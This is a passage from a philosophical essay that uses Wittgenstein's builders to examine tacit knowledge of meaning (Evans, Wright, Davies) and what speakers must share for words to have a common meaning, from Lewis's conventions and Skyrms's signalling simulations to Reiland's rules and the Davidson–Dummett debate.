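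On Rabern's theory, all four calls contain the same silent words, so if B lost the silent "put", he would lose all four calls at once. But he would also lose all four if he went deaf, or forgot the routine that Parikh treats as the background to the calls. No injury could take away "put" and spare the rest of the routine, so the test cannot show whether "put" was ever there. The test would be slightly more informative in Perry's story, where B fetches stones in the morning and builds with them in the afternoon. If B forgot "block" in both routines at the same time, that would suggest that a single state underlies his use of the word in both, even though every call was still a single word.

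### Davies's grid

Evans counted 20 states for a theory of 21 clauses, and Wright thought the discrepancy revealed a fault. The clause without a matching state is the one about combining names and predicates. A speaker who has Evans's dispositions for all the names and predicates already understands every sentence, so that clause adds nothing to the explanation of the speaker's understanding, even though the theory could not derive the meaning of any sentence without it.

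Martin Davies made a related comparison in a 1987 paper, where he asked whether a "5% difference" can matter. The philosophical blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains that one of his theories has 21 clauses and the other has 20, because it drops the clause about combination and puts its content into the clause for each of the ten predicates. By its clause for "F", "F" with any name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. Speakers who had learned by either theory would lose ten sentences whenever they lost a word, so we could not tell from the loss of single words which theory was right for them. Davies suggested looking instead at how people *revise* what they understand.

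Here is how this might work on the building site. A used to take stones at the wall, but now he wants B to leave them at the foot of the ladder. He teaches B the new arrangement with the order "b, block" and nothing else, and then says "c, slab". Neither word occurred in the lesson. If a single rule of combination tells B to bring the stones to A, the lesson has changed that rule, and B will leave three slabs at the ladder. If each noun has its own instruction to bring stones to A, only the one for "block" has changed, and he will carry the slabs to the wall. (He might also guess that A was tired of people crowding round him, so the theorist would need more than one trial.)

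Davies had another reason for bringing in revision. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences one by one, in a grid of memory cells with ten rows and ten columns. Two nutrients keep the cells alive. If the supply fails along one row, the speaker loses ten sentences that contain the same name, as if a clause for that name had disappeared, though the speaker never had one. The sentences were lost together only because their cells shared a supply line, which has nothing to do with the information in them. Revision would distinguish this speaker from one who has a single state for the name "a". If "a" came to refer to somebody new, the speaker with the grid would have to change ten cells separately, whereas the other would change all ten sentences together.

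*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this closes the gap, since somebody might invent another physical arrangement that imitated the pattern of revision. We could add wires that copied every correction from one cell to the rest of its row. But a mechanism that applies whatever the speaker learns about "a" to every sentence containing "a" already does what a clause for "a" is meant to do, and it is hard to see what more the structured theory should require. The post's more serious objection is that matching the theory to the causes of a person's behaviour, however closely, does not tell us what the person *knows*.

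### Rules or fragments

When Evans uses evidence from learning, he assumes that people who cope with new sentences have picked up the structure of the old ones. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption since the 1960s, when A. S. Reber began to study what he called implicit learning.

In a typical experiment, people memorize strings of letters without being told that the strings follow an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may come after which. The experimenter then tells them there were rules and asks them to sort new strings into those that obey the rules and those that don't. People usually do better than chance but can say very little about what the rules are. Reber concluded that they had learned abstract rules without being aware of it.

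Memory for fragments is a simpler explanation of this apparent tacit knowledge. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries*, a 2018 study, lists the fragments a person could remember from the string NVJTVJ, which are the pairs NV, VJ, JT and TV, and the triplets NVJ, VJT, JTV and TVJ. Every pair of neighbouring letters in the new string TVJTVJ also occurs in the old one. A person who remembered only a few pairs would find the new string familiar and accept it, without having any rule for whole strings.

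*Chunking or not chunking?* (2012) reports that most recent studies favoured this kind of explanation, and several experiments had shown people relying on remembered fragments. But the question remains open. According to the 2018 study, both sides have produced credible results, and the grammars are part of the difficulty, because a rule about which letter may follow which is very nearly a list of permitted pairs. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (2020) mentions another possibility, that people pick out relevant features from the preceding letters as they go along.

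People's success with new cases in the experiments shows that they have learned something that extends beyond the old ones, but it may be less than the rule the experimenter had in mind. This supports a warning rather than a conclusion about language, and for the builders the warning applies more to recognising an order than to carrying it out. B might use fragments of earlier orders to recognise "c, beam" as the sort of thing A says, but he would not learn from them to bring three beams.

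B might still understand a new order without having a clause for each word. Suppose he remembers "c, slab" and "b, beam" as whole orders. He could respond to "c, beam" by bringing the kind of stone he brought for "b, beam" in the number he brought for "c, slab". He would then pass Evans's test of learning, even though he has stored a list. His result on the test of loss would be odd, because if he forgot "c, slab" he could work it out again from the orders he still remembered. The theorist would have to test him quite a lot before choosing between the theories.

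### Whether such states are knowledge

Suppose B passes every test, and has one state for "slab" that explains how he learned, lost and revised the four orders that contain it. Evans himself did not think this state would be a belief. He compared it to the state of a rat that avoids a food because the food once made it ill. We may say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only keeps the rat away from the food. A person with the same belief could hide the food from the children, serve it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and what they want. Wright adds that if the rat put some of the food in the experimenter's tea, we would have to reconsider whether it has a belief.

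A speaker's state for "a" resembles the rat's more than the person's. It helps the speaker understand sentences that contain "a" and does nothing else. Wright asks what desire makes the speaker use it this way, and what other use a different desire would lead to, and he finds no answer. Johnson and Lepore retell Stich's example of the same isolation. Suppose your tacit grammar includes a certain rule about noun phrases, and you believe a rich linguist who tells you that you will receive a million dollars if noun phrases obey this rule. If you also believed the rule, you would conclude that you were about to be rich, but no such thought occurs to you.

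Evans accepted all this, and used "tacit knowledge" for states that he did not count as knowledge in the usual sense. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes more bluntly that a state is not knowledge of any kind, tacit or otherwise, if it has no connection with the speaker's reasons and does not require the speaker to have any concepts.

Wright's own main objection is that we can describe such states without mentioning meaning. We could keep the list of 100 sentences and add a remark about causes, such as that one brain state contributes to the speaker's response to every sentence containing "a". The remark covers everything that the facts about learning and loss reveal, but does not specify what "a" refers to. According to the blog post, Alexander Miller replies that if a theory is satisfactory only when it gives sentences the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning whatever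 its clauses mention. This seems a fair defence of calling it a theory of meaning, but it does not show that the speaker has any grasp of the clauses.

Wright also objects that Evans's account is circular. Evans explains knowing a name by what the speaker does with predicates they already know, and knowing a predicate by what they do with names. Wright grants that our ordinary idea of understanding a word has the same feature, but when we describe a disposition, he expects us to be able to say independently what it is a disposition to do. The circularity is less of a problem for the builders, because we can watch what each of B's states makes him do. His state for "slab" takes him to the slabs, and his state for "c" makes him stop at three.

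Wright tentatively offers a comparison with homing pigeons in place of Evans's account. A scientist who wanted to explain how pigeons find their way could write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense in a strange place and works out which way it should fly. The scientist would then try to find out whether the bird's nervous system embodies the program. Nobody would have to say that pigeons *know* the program. A theory of meaning might likewise describe a program that speakers embody, and its clauses would not have to match their dispositions one by one. Wright admits that "embody" still needs to be explained here.

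If pigeons can do without knowledge, perhaps speakers can too. Johnson and Lepore discuss an argument that takes this further by comparing understanding a language with digestion. A healthy stomach accepts some foods and rejects others. Its owner cannot say how it does this, and nobody credits the owner with tacit knowledge of a theory of digestion. The usual reply is that understanding a language gives people beliefs, for example about what somebody has just told them, while digestion does not. This reply supports crediting B with tacit knowledge only if he has beliefs about A's calls and doesn't merely set off when he hears them.

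### Reasons for speaking

Two recent defences of knowledge of meaning start, like Dummett's, from the fact that people speak for reasons. In *Reason and Language*, Heck contrasts a man coughing when he wakes up with the same man telling his wife that he loves her. The cough just happens, but telling her is something he does and is responsible for. Heck argues from this that competent speakers consciously know what utterances in their language mean.

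Heck supports this with an example from the philosopher H. P. Grice. A professor writes a reference for a student that says only that he is punctual and has excellent penmanship. Readers gather that the student is no good by asking why the professor, who knows what such letters are for, said *that* and nothing else. Heck argues that they could not ask this question unless the professor had meant to say what he said.

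Something similar can happen on the building site. A has been calling for blocks all morning, and the wall needs three more to finish the row, but he calls "Slab!" B may look at the wall to see what has changed. If he does, he is treating the call as something A did for a reason, not just as a signal to start walking.

A can use the call for more than getting a slab. Suppose the slabs are stacked at the far end of the site, and A wants to eat the last of the bread while B is away. He doesn't need a slab, but he calls "Slab!" because he knows the call will send B to the stack. His knowledge has combined with a belief about where the slabs are and a desire for bread, as beliefs ought to on Evans's view, and he has done with the word what Wright's rat did with the poison.

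This does not contradict Evans, who denied only that people have beliefs corresponding to the clauses for single words. He could allow that they have ordinary knowledge of what whole sentences mean. Heck's argument is also about whole utterances, and deliberately leaves aside how their meanings depend on their parts. In the four-word language, however, the clause for a word is also the clause for a whole order, so A can know the entry for "slab" in the full sense, even though he could not state it. Evans's objection to calling the clauses knowledge therefore has least force in this language, where his test also has nothing to detect.

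Natalia Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers know the structure as well. She distinguishes implicit knowledge, which speakers cannot put into words but can reason with, from the isolated tacit states that Evans described. She holds that speakers have implicit knowledge both of what words mean and of what difference combining them makes.

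1. A fact can be somebody's reason for doing something only if they know it.
2. People speak as they do, and interpret others as they do, partly because of facts about what words mean and how they combine.
3. So people know these facts.

Some philosophers hold that acting on a reason one does not know to be true breaks a rule of rational action. Waights Hickman argues that if they are right, and speakers do not know the facts about meaning that they act on, then everyone who speaks for these reasons is systematically irrational. She makes no claim about how the brain processes sentences. She does not see it as a problem that speakers would fail to recognise the theory if shown it, since infants and animals also know things they could not recognise in words.

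Her opponents reject the second premise. Jennifer Hornsby, for instance, accepts that people know what their words mean but denies that they ordinarily use this knowledge when they talk. Gauker's tourist, who asks the way to a church, would be an example.

Judging by the sixteen orders, the premise seems right about words but doubtful about the rule for combining them. A says "c" rather than "b" because he wants three slabs, so what "c" contributes to the order is one of his reasons for saying it. B can also use part of an order. If the wind drowns out the letter and he hears only "slab", he may walk to the slabs and look back for A to hold up some fingers. He is then using what he knows about one word for a purpose other than working out a whole order. But A never has occasion to choose the rule of combination over another rule, and B never has occasion to act on it apart from the words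 it combines. The clause for combination also had no role in Evans's account.

### Hacker against the calculus

Hacker (2012), in *Two Conceptions of Language*, thinks the search for hidden knowledge is a mistake. In what he calls the calculus conception of language, people work out the meaning of an utterance from the meanings of its words, much as a logician derives a theorem from axioms. Since people are not aware of doing this, supporters of this conception say that the knowledge is tacit and the calculation unconscious. Hacker contrasts this with a conception he takes from the later Wittgenstein, in which people who learn a language learn to take part in language games. They acquire techniques for using words, and understanding is an ability, not the result of a process.

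One of Hacker's arguments is that nobody can be guided by a rule they don't know, or justify what they did by a rule they couldn't understand. He concludes that nobody follows the clauses of a theory that only a semanticist can read. This is a strong objection to anyone who says that speakers *follow* the clauses, but Evans did not say that. He thought the clauses describe the causes of what speakers do.

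Hacker also thinks there is no real mystery about how we understand new sentences. Theorists of the calculus explain how a hearer works out what a new sentence means, but they say little about the speaker who made it up. A speaker does not calculate the meaning of what he is about to say. When A says "d, beam" for the first time, he knows what he wants and says so, and Hacker thinks B's understanding of the order is no more mysterious than A's.

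Hacker is right that people don't find new sentences mysterious. But we can still ask why B, after his fall, lost four orders together and kept the other twelve. Hacker could answer that knowing how to use "slab" is a single ability, which B exercised in all four orders, so when he lost it he lost all four. This is a good answer, and it doesn't require B to have any hidden knowledge. It is also close to what Evans meant by a disposition for each word, except that Evans wanted to know what in B the ability depends on.

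## What a community must share for its words to have a common meaning

When B fell off the scaffold and forgot "slab", A could still call for slabs. Each man's use of the word depends on something in him, which may be different in A and B. Yet we want to say that "slab" has one meaning on the site. For this to be true, the two men might have to share any of the following.

- Matching responses: B brings a stone that A accepts when A calls for one.
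- The same way of classifying stones: A and B go by the same features when they tell slabs from other stones.
- Mutual expectations: A calls "Slab!" because he expects B to bring a slab, and B relies on A to use the call in the usual way.
- A common standard: both men treat some deliveries as correct and others as mistakes, and they agree about which are which.

Two builders can have matching responses without anything else on the list, and philosophers disagree about how much more a common meaning requires.

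### Sorting by shape and sorting by weight

Harris allows that A might tell the stones apart by shape and B by weight. Suppose every slab on the site is flat and weighs about 40 kilograms, and every beam is long and weighs about 25. A goes by how a stone looks, while B, who works in a dark shed, goes by how heavy it feels. For years B brings the stones A wants, and neither the two men nor the theorist who watches the deliveries have any reason to think that A and B sort them differently.

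One day the quarry sends a slab of pumice, which is as flat as the others but weighs only 25 kilograms. A calls "Beam!", and B brings the pumice slab, sorting stones exactly as he always has. If there are 500 stones on the site, A and B agree about 499 of them, and nothing in those 499 cases makes either man's way of sorting the right one. The entry "'slab' means slab" favours A, but only because English speakers call a flat stone a slab even if it is light.

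What the men do next may settle the matter. If A pushes the stone away and calls "Beam!" again, and B learns to look at shapes, the theorist can keep the entry. If A uses the pumice as a beam and keeps accepting light, flat stones when he calls "Beam!", the theorist will have to rewrite the entry.

A will probably get his way, since he decides what goes into the wall. Staudacher's *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms* (2010) allows for this kind of inequality in a theory of meaning. No single speaker can give a word of a public language its meaning, yet the speakers together somehow do. Staudacher thinks that conventions explain this only in part, and that we also need social norms, which give some people more power than others. On the building site, only A can refuse a stone. If the two builders had equal standing, they might disagree about the pumice slab for years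 and still finish the wall.

### Which books are blue

People can also cooperate when they disagree about many cases. Parikh shows this with two professors, Ann and Bob. Ann has left her topology book at home and asks Bob to bring it. When he asks what it looks like, she says, "It is blue." Ann has 1,000 books and would call 250 of them blue. Bob would call 225 of those and 75 others blue, 300 in all, so they disagree about 100 books.

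We can work out how much the remark helps him.

1. Without it, Bob would have to look through half of the books on average, which is 500.
2. The topology book is one of Ann's 250 blue books, and Bob counts 225 of these as blue. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among his 300, and if it is, he will find it after 150 books on average.
3. There is a 10% chance that it isn't. He then looks through all 300 in vain and through half of the other 700 on average, which makes 650.
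4. On average he looks through 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 650 = 200 books, which is 60% fewer than 500.

If Bob had agreed with Ann about all 250 books, he would have looked through 125 on average, 75% fewer than without the remark. Their disagreement therefore adds only 75 books to his search, while the remark saves him 300. Parikh says the saving is *at least* 60% because Bob would turn next to books that are arguably blue. If all 25 of the books he had missed were among 100 such borderline books, he would look through only 170 on average, a saving of 66%.

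Parikh concludes that Ann conveys no proposition to Bob, since they understand the sentence differently. This seems right if a proposition has to be true of the same books for both of them. But Bob does learn that the book is one Ann would call blue, and he can use this only because he expects her blue books to be mostly the same as his. If he thought she used colour words at random, he would have no reason to start with the books he calls blue. Ann and Bob do not need to classify books the same way, but they still need expectations about each other.

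Two people may also apply a word to exactly the same things but associate different ideas with it. A might think of slabs as stones that can crush your fingers, and B might think of them as stones you can sit on at lunch, yet B still brings the right stone whenever A calls for a slab. Whether they have two concepts of a slab, or one concept and two opinions about slabs, depends on how finely we distinguish concepts.

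Bob's expectations about Ann don't all have to be true either. Suppose he assumes that she calls the same books blue as he does. He is wrong about 100 of them, but he still starts with his 300 blue books, and the topology book is among them nine times out of ten. An account of meaning that relies on expectations has to allow for some false ones.

### Expecting what others will do

David Lewis gave the best-known account of this kind in *Convention* (1969) and revised it in "Languages and Language" (1975). He began with coordination problems, in which people need their actions to fit together and could achieve this in more than one way. Lepore and Stone retell one of his examples in *David Lewis on Convention*. If a telephone call is cut off and both people redial at once, neither gets through, so one must dial while the other waits. In Oberlin, where Lewis grew up, the original caller redialed.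 Having the other person redial would have worked just as well, but each had to know which to expect.

A and B have a problem of this kind whenever A needs a stone. They solve it through a regularity in their behavior. When A wants a slab, he calls "Slab!" and B brings one, and they use the other three words in the same way. Indrek Reiland restates Lewis's conditions for a convention in *Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules* (2024). Applied to the builders' tribe, the conditions are as follows.

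1. Almost everyone in the tribe conforms to the regularity.
2. They believe that almost everyone does.
3. They expect this to continue, which gives each of them a reason to conform too.
4. They would rather have everyone conform than everyone except a few.
5. Another regularity could have served instead, such as one in which "slab" and "beam" changed places.
6. All this is common knowledge, so that each of them knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

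A convention can arise without anyone stating it, so the tribe could have one for "slab" even though its members could never have discussed what the word should mean. According to Lepore and Stone, Russell and Quine both pointed out that people could not have created the first language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree in. Lewis answers that people first coordinate by luck, or because one solution happens to stand out. They then have a precedent, and each further success gives them more reason to expect the same thing next time.

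To apply this to language, Lewis treats a language as an abstract pairing of sentences with meanings, much like the contents of the theorist's notebook. A population uses a given language if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that you are truthful if you utter a sentence only when you believe what it means in the language, and trusting if you believe what other people's sentences mean in it. This sense of truthfulness doesn't apply to the builders, because they only give orders. For orders, Lewis says the hearer is the one who must be truthful, so B is truthful if he tries to make A's order come true.

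Lewis also had an account of signals much simpler than sentences. Lepore and Stone illustrate it with the story of Paul Revere, who had to prepare the militia's defences against the British. The sexton of the Old North Church was to hang one lantern in the belfry if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. One lantern could mean that they were coming by land, or be an instruction to prepare the land defences, or both. Similarly, "Slab!" could mean that A needs a slab or that B is to bring one.

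In *Convention*, Lewis distinguishes indicative from imperative signals by who has to use judgement. A signal is indicative if the convention fixes the sender's part and the receiver decides how to respond. It is imperative if the sender decides what should be done and the convention fixes the receiver's response. "Slab!" is imperative because A looks at the wall and decides that it needs a slab, while B has nothing to decide. If B regularly looked at the wall himself and chose a stone partly on the basis of A's call, the call would be closer to a report of what A needs.

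Lepore and Stone think this way of describing signals is too coarse for a human language. "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" suit the same occasions and lead to the same response, but they mean different things. Lewis expected the grammar of the whole language to separate such sentences. The four-word language has no grammar, so we can separate them only by asking who decides.

Lewis argued that A can expect truthfulness in a language even if he has no idea what a language is, because he needs only expectations about particular cases. When A calls "Slab!" on Tuesday, he expects B to bring one of *those* stones and would be surprised by a beam. He would expect much the same on Wednesday, or if it were raining, or if his cousin were fetching. The theorist can sum up these expectations by saying that A expects people to follow the four entries, but A need not think of them that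 way. Likewise, a shepherd can expect each of his sheep to come home in the evening without ever thinking that all members of his flock return at dusk.

Lewis allowed that speakers may have so many particular expectations only because of something in their heads, such as an unconscious grammar, but he thought this made no difference to whether they had a convention. He also said he knew of no objective sense in which a population used one grammar rather than another that gave the same sentences the same meanings. So on his account the builders share what the theory of meaning says about whole orders, but the account doesn't favour Rabern's clauses over a list.

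Until the pumice slab arrives, the builders conform equally well to a language in which "slab" means a flat stone and to one in which it means a heavy stone. If A expects flat stones while B thinks of heavy ones, it is unclear which language their convention concerns. Jackman, in *Convention and Language*, makes the more general objection that Lewis's account requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", which conflicts with how we describe their thoughts when we assume that they share a language. We would ordinarily say that A wants a slab and that B knows he wants one, as though both had the same thought. If what each man thinks is settled by how he sorts stones on his own, this description is wrong, even though it caused no misunderstanding before the pumice slab arrived.

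### Codes without expectations

People with only four words would need to know a great deal to meet Lewis's conditions for a convention. Lepore and Stone describe a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which an isolated population believes that its language is the only possible one. These people don't know that another regularity could have worked as well, so they have no convention by Lewis's definition, but it would be strange to deny that they speak a language. The tribe of §6 could easily be in this position, since it may never have met anyone who called a slab anything else.

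*Language Use Without Conventions* describes hypothetical people who keep to the state language because harsh laws forbid every other. They may conform out of fear of the police, but they certainly use the language. In *Imitation and conventional communication*, Moore (2012) argues that Lewis's followers have exaggerated what taking part in a convention requires, since children must take part in conventions before they can talk, or they could never learn to talk. He thinks children could learn conventions by imitation. This fits the tribe's children, who repeat words after their teacher.

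Computer simulations show how much simple learners can do without any expectations. Philosophers and game theorists have studied such learners for many years, and Brian Skyrms discusses them at length in *Signals* (2010). The example below adapts such a simulation to the building site.

1. A has a bowl for each kind of stone he might need. Each bowl contains four slips of paper, one for each call. B has a bowl for each call, containing one slip for each kind of stone.
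2. When A needs a slab, he draws a slip at random from his slab bowl and calls out the word on it. B draws a slip from the bowl for that word and brings the stone it names.
3. If B brings a slab, both men put back the slips they drew and add another of the same kind. If he brings anything else, they just put the slips back.
4. They repeat this thousands of times with whatever stone A needs next.

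At first B brings the right stone a quarter of the time. After one success with a slab, two of the five slips in A's slab bowl are for the call that worked, and two of the five in B's bowl for that call are for a slab. The next time A needs a slab, their chance of success is (2/5 × 2/5) + 3 × (1/5 × 1/4), or 31%. Each success makes the next one more likely, and in most runs the men develop a reliable code. They could end up with any of the 24 possible pairings of calls with stones, depending on luck.

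Mathematicians have proved that if A needs only two kinds of stone, equally often, and has two calls, he and B will almost certainly arrive at a perfect code. With four kinds and four calls, they can get stuck with an imperfect one. For example, A might use the same call for slabs and beams, and two different calls for blocks. If he needs all four kinds equally often, B can then bring the right stone at most three quarters of the time.

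The men with the bowls have matching responses, but they expect nothing of each other. A program that imitates them needs only a table of numbers. Lewis could reply that the men have a code without a convention. Lepore and Stone say something similar about the dances of honeybees and point out that people can coordinate by habit. A family may take the same seats at dinner every night although nobody would mind a change.

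We could find out whether A relies on habit or on expectations by giving him a new assistant. Suppose A has watched this man work in another valley, where builders bring a beam at "slab" and a slab at "beam". If A relies on expectations, he will call "Beam!" the first time he wants a slab. Suppose instead that he relies on habit, drawing his calls from the bowls, and that past successes have left his slab bowl with 101 slips for "slab" and one for each of the other calls. Then there is a 3% chance that he will call anything but "Slab!", and he will go on calling it and getting beams for a long time.

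Expectations let a builder adjust to what he knows about the person in front of him, which the bowls cannot do. But a slow-witted A who failed the test with the stranger would still be understood by his own tribe. It seems harsh to say that his "slab" has no meaning in common with theirs. Lewis's conditions describe an intelligent way of maintaining a common code, but they are too strong as a minimum requirement for common meaning.

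### When the builders want different things

Jessica Keiser accepts much of Lewis's picture of conventions but thinks that he idealised what people use language for. In *Non-Ideal Foundations of Language*, she rejects the assumptions that using a language consists in exchanging information, that language exists solely or mainly to solve the problem of communicating, and that it rests on common interests. Lewis started with assertions between people who want to help one another learn about the world, then extended his account to other uses. Keiser replies that people also use language to manipulate, exclude and harm others, and that those who regularly suffer this are less likely to see it as an exception.

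The builders fit the first assumption poorly, since A gives B orders rather than information. They fit the second very well, since Wittgenstein stipulated that their language serves for communication between them and gave it no other use. The assumption about common interests is the doubtful one for them. Lewis required the people in a convention to reach what he called a coordination equilibrium, in which nobody would gain if any one person, himself or somebody else, acted differently. An ordinary equilibrium requires only that nobody would gain by changing his own behaviour. Keiser quotes Lewis's example of nasty people who want to dress like the majority but would also like a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Everybody dresses alike, but this isn't a convention, because some of them wish their enemies would dress differently.

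Suppose that the owner of the site fines A for every wrong call and gives the money to B. B is paid to bring whatever A calls for, so he still does best by bringing a slab at "Slab!". But he also hopes that A will make mistakes, so the two are no longer in a coordination equilibrium, and by Lewis's definition their convention has ended. Yet A calls and B fetches as before, and nobody would say that "slab" lost its meaning when the owner introduced the fine. Keiser seems right that a common meaning can survive a good deal of ill will.

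Lepore and Stone use results from game theory to explain a limit to this. If the sender's and receiver's interests conflict and signals take no effort or resources to make, the receiver often does best to ignore them. Signals can remain useful if people deal with one another repeatedly and can punish those who abuse the signals. A got the last of the bread by sending B on one needless walk, but if he did this all day and B caught on, B might stop responding.

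Keiser proposes that speakers have conventions for directing one another's attention, which they can use for friendly or hostile purposes. On this view, A's call directs B's attention to slabs. We would still need B's training or A's authority over him to explain why he fetches one instead of merely looking at the stack.

### A rule in force

Lewis explains conventions without appealing to rules. A convention gives people reasons to conform, but stronger reasons can outweigh them. Suppose the wall begins to lean just as A calls "Slab!", and B grabs a beam to prop it up. If the call depends only on a convention, B had a better reason to bring a beam and violated nothing. If it depends on a rule, B broke the rule, and was right to. Reiland thinks this difference is essential. A rule stays in force even when someone has a good reason to break it, or would prefer not to have it.

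Reiland's main argument concerns the difference between uttering a sentence and using it with its meaning. Someone who says "Bertrand is British" to test a microphone utters an English sentence but doesn't say anything about Bertrand. Those who explain meaning by conventions usually hold that we use a sentence with its meaning when we *try* to use it in the conventional way. He objects that liars don't try to do this. If I tell you that Ludwig was German, knowing that he was Austrian, I deliberately depart from the practice of saying what one believes. Yet I have still said that Ludwig was German, and you could not be deceived if I hadn't.

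The example needs some changes to work for orders. When A sent B away in order to eat the bread, he did want B to fetch a slab, so he used the call in the conventional way. But suppose B has slipped off home, and A calls "Slab!" so that the foreman will think B is at work. A knows that nobody will bring a slab, and he isn't trying to get one. Yet the trick works only because he is still giving the usual order, or at least using the call with its usual meaning.

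Reiland's alternative is that an expression has a meaning if a rule says when people may use it. For the builders, the rule might be:

> A may call "Slab!" if and only if he wants B to bring him a slab.

A uses the call with its meaning if this rule is in force for him, whether or not he obeys it, just as the rule about moving pawns is in force for a chess player who cheats. Reiland thinks that the rules of a community's language are in force by default, because its members accept them, but that a speaker can opt out, for example by making it clear that he is only practising his pronunciation.

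This accounts well for A's trick on the foreman, but a defender of conventions has a reply that Reiland doesn't consider. A isn't trying to conform to the convention, but he wants the foreman to think he is. Perhaps using a word with its meaning is presenting oneself as conforming, as liars do, unlike people testing a microphone. If so, the argument from deliberate misuse doesn't show that we need rules.

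It is also hard to say what would count as accepting the rule in a tribe that cannot state it. For Reiland, a rule is a proposition about what people are permitted or required to do. The builders could still show that they accept something like a rule. For example, A might call "Slab!" when he meant "Beam!" and slap his own forehead instead of blaming B. If they never did anything like this, the theorist would have no reason to write "may" in the notebook.

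A common standard doesn't depend on people enforcing it, though. *Language Use Without Conventions* points out that kind and tolerant people could use a language even if they never objected to anyone's mistakes. If B brings a beam when A calls "Slab!", a tolerant A may smile, fetch the slab himself and say nothing. He can still regard the beam as the wrong stone, and the theorist may notice that he never walks to the stack after B has brought the right one. Still, a common standard is hardest to detect among people who tolerate mistakes in this way.

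### Whether anything must be shared beforehand

Everything considered so far, from the slips in the bowls to Reiland's rules, is something A and B have before A speaks. Donald Davidson denied that communication depends on sharing anything of this kind. The title of his paper "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) is what Mrs Malaprop says in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". The audience understands her immediately, although nobody has learned that "derangement" means arrangement.

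Davidson distinguishes two kinds of theory. A hearer's *prior theory* is how he is prepared to interpret a speaker before the speaker says anything, and his *passing theory* is how he actually interprets the speaker's words on the occasion. The speaker's prior theory is what he believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and his passing theory is the one he intends the hearer to use.

1. Communication succeeds if the speaker and hearer share a passing theory.
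2. A passing theory covers slips, nicknames and new words, so people can't have learned it in advance, and it may be good for only one conversation.
3. People do learn their prior theories in advance, but these can differ without preventing communication.
4. So what people have to share they have not learned beforehand, and what they have learned beforehand they do not have to share.

Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language" if a language is, as many philosophers and linguists have supposed, a definite structure that speakers acquire and then apply to cases.

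Suppose that A, half asleep, calls "Pillow!" and B brings a pillar. The tribe has no such word, and B was never taught it. He works out what A wants because the word sounds like "pillar" and he can see a gap in the wall that needs one. During this delivery, "pillow" means pillar on the site.

The example supports the claim that A and B don't have to share every word in advance, but it also shows how much B relies on his lessons. If A made a new sound every time, B would have only the gap in the wall to go by. He might still bring the right stone, but the sound would not have helped him. Mrs Malaprop's audience likewise has to know the phrase she is aiming at. Davidson does not deny that prior theories are useful, only that they must be the same for both speakers. He is probably right about any particular word, but the claim is less plausible for all of a speaker's words at once.

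Michael Dummett replied to Davidson in the same year, and they disagreed partly about what a language is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an idiolect, which we can specify by looking at one person alone, from a social language, which we can specify only by looking at a community. Davidson makes languages even narrower than idiolects, since a passing theory may fit a person's speech only for a few minutes and only with one hearer. Dummett thought that the social language comes first, and that an idiolect is just one person's incomplete and partly mistaken grasp of it. What a speaker means can also differ from what her words mean. Mrs Malaprop says "derangement" when she means "arrangement", but she would not want to insist that the word means that, because she holds herself responsible to the way others use it.

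Dummett also denied that hearers normally interpret, in the sense of forming a theory about what somebody's words mean. They do this when something goes wrong. When A calls "Pillar!", B simply gets one, but if A calls "Pillow!", B needs to work out what A means.

Davidson later answered that people have good practical reasons to talk as their neighbours do, but that someone who doesn't can still mean something and be understood. This is true of the sleepy A, who gets his pillar despite using the wrong word. But Dummett can explain why we call this a mistake. If A hears what he has said and calls again, "Pillar!", when the pillar is already in front of him, he is correcting his word, since B brought the right stone. For Davidson, A had nothing left to correct once B understood him.
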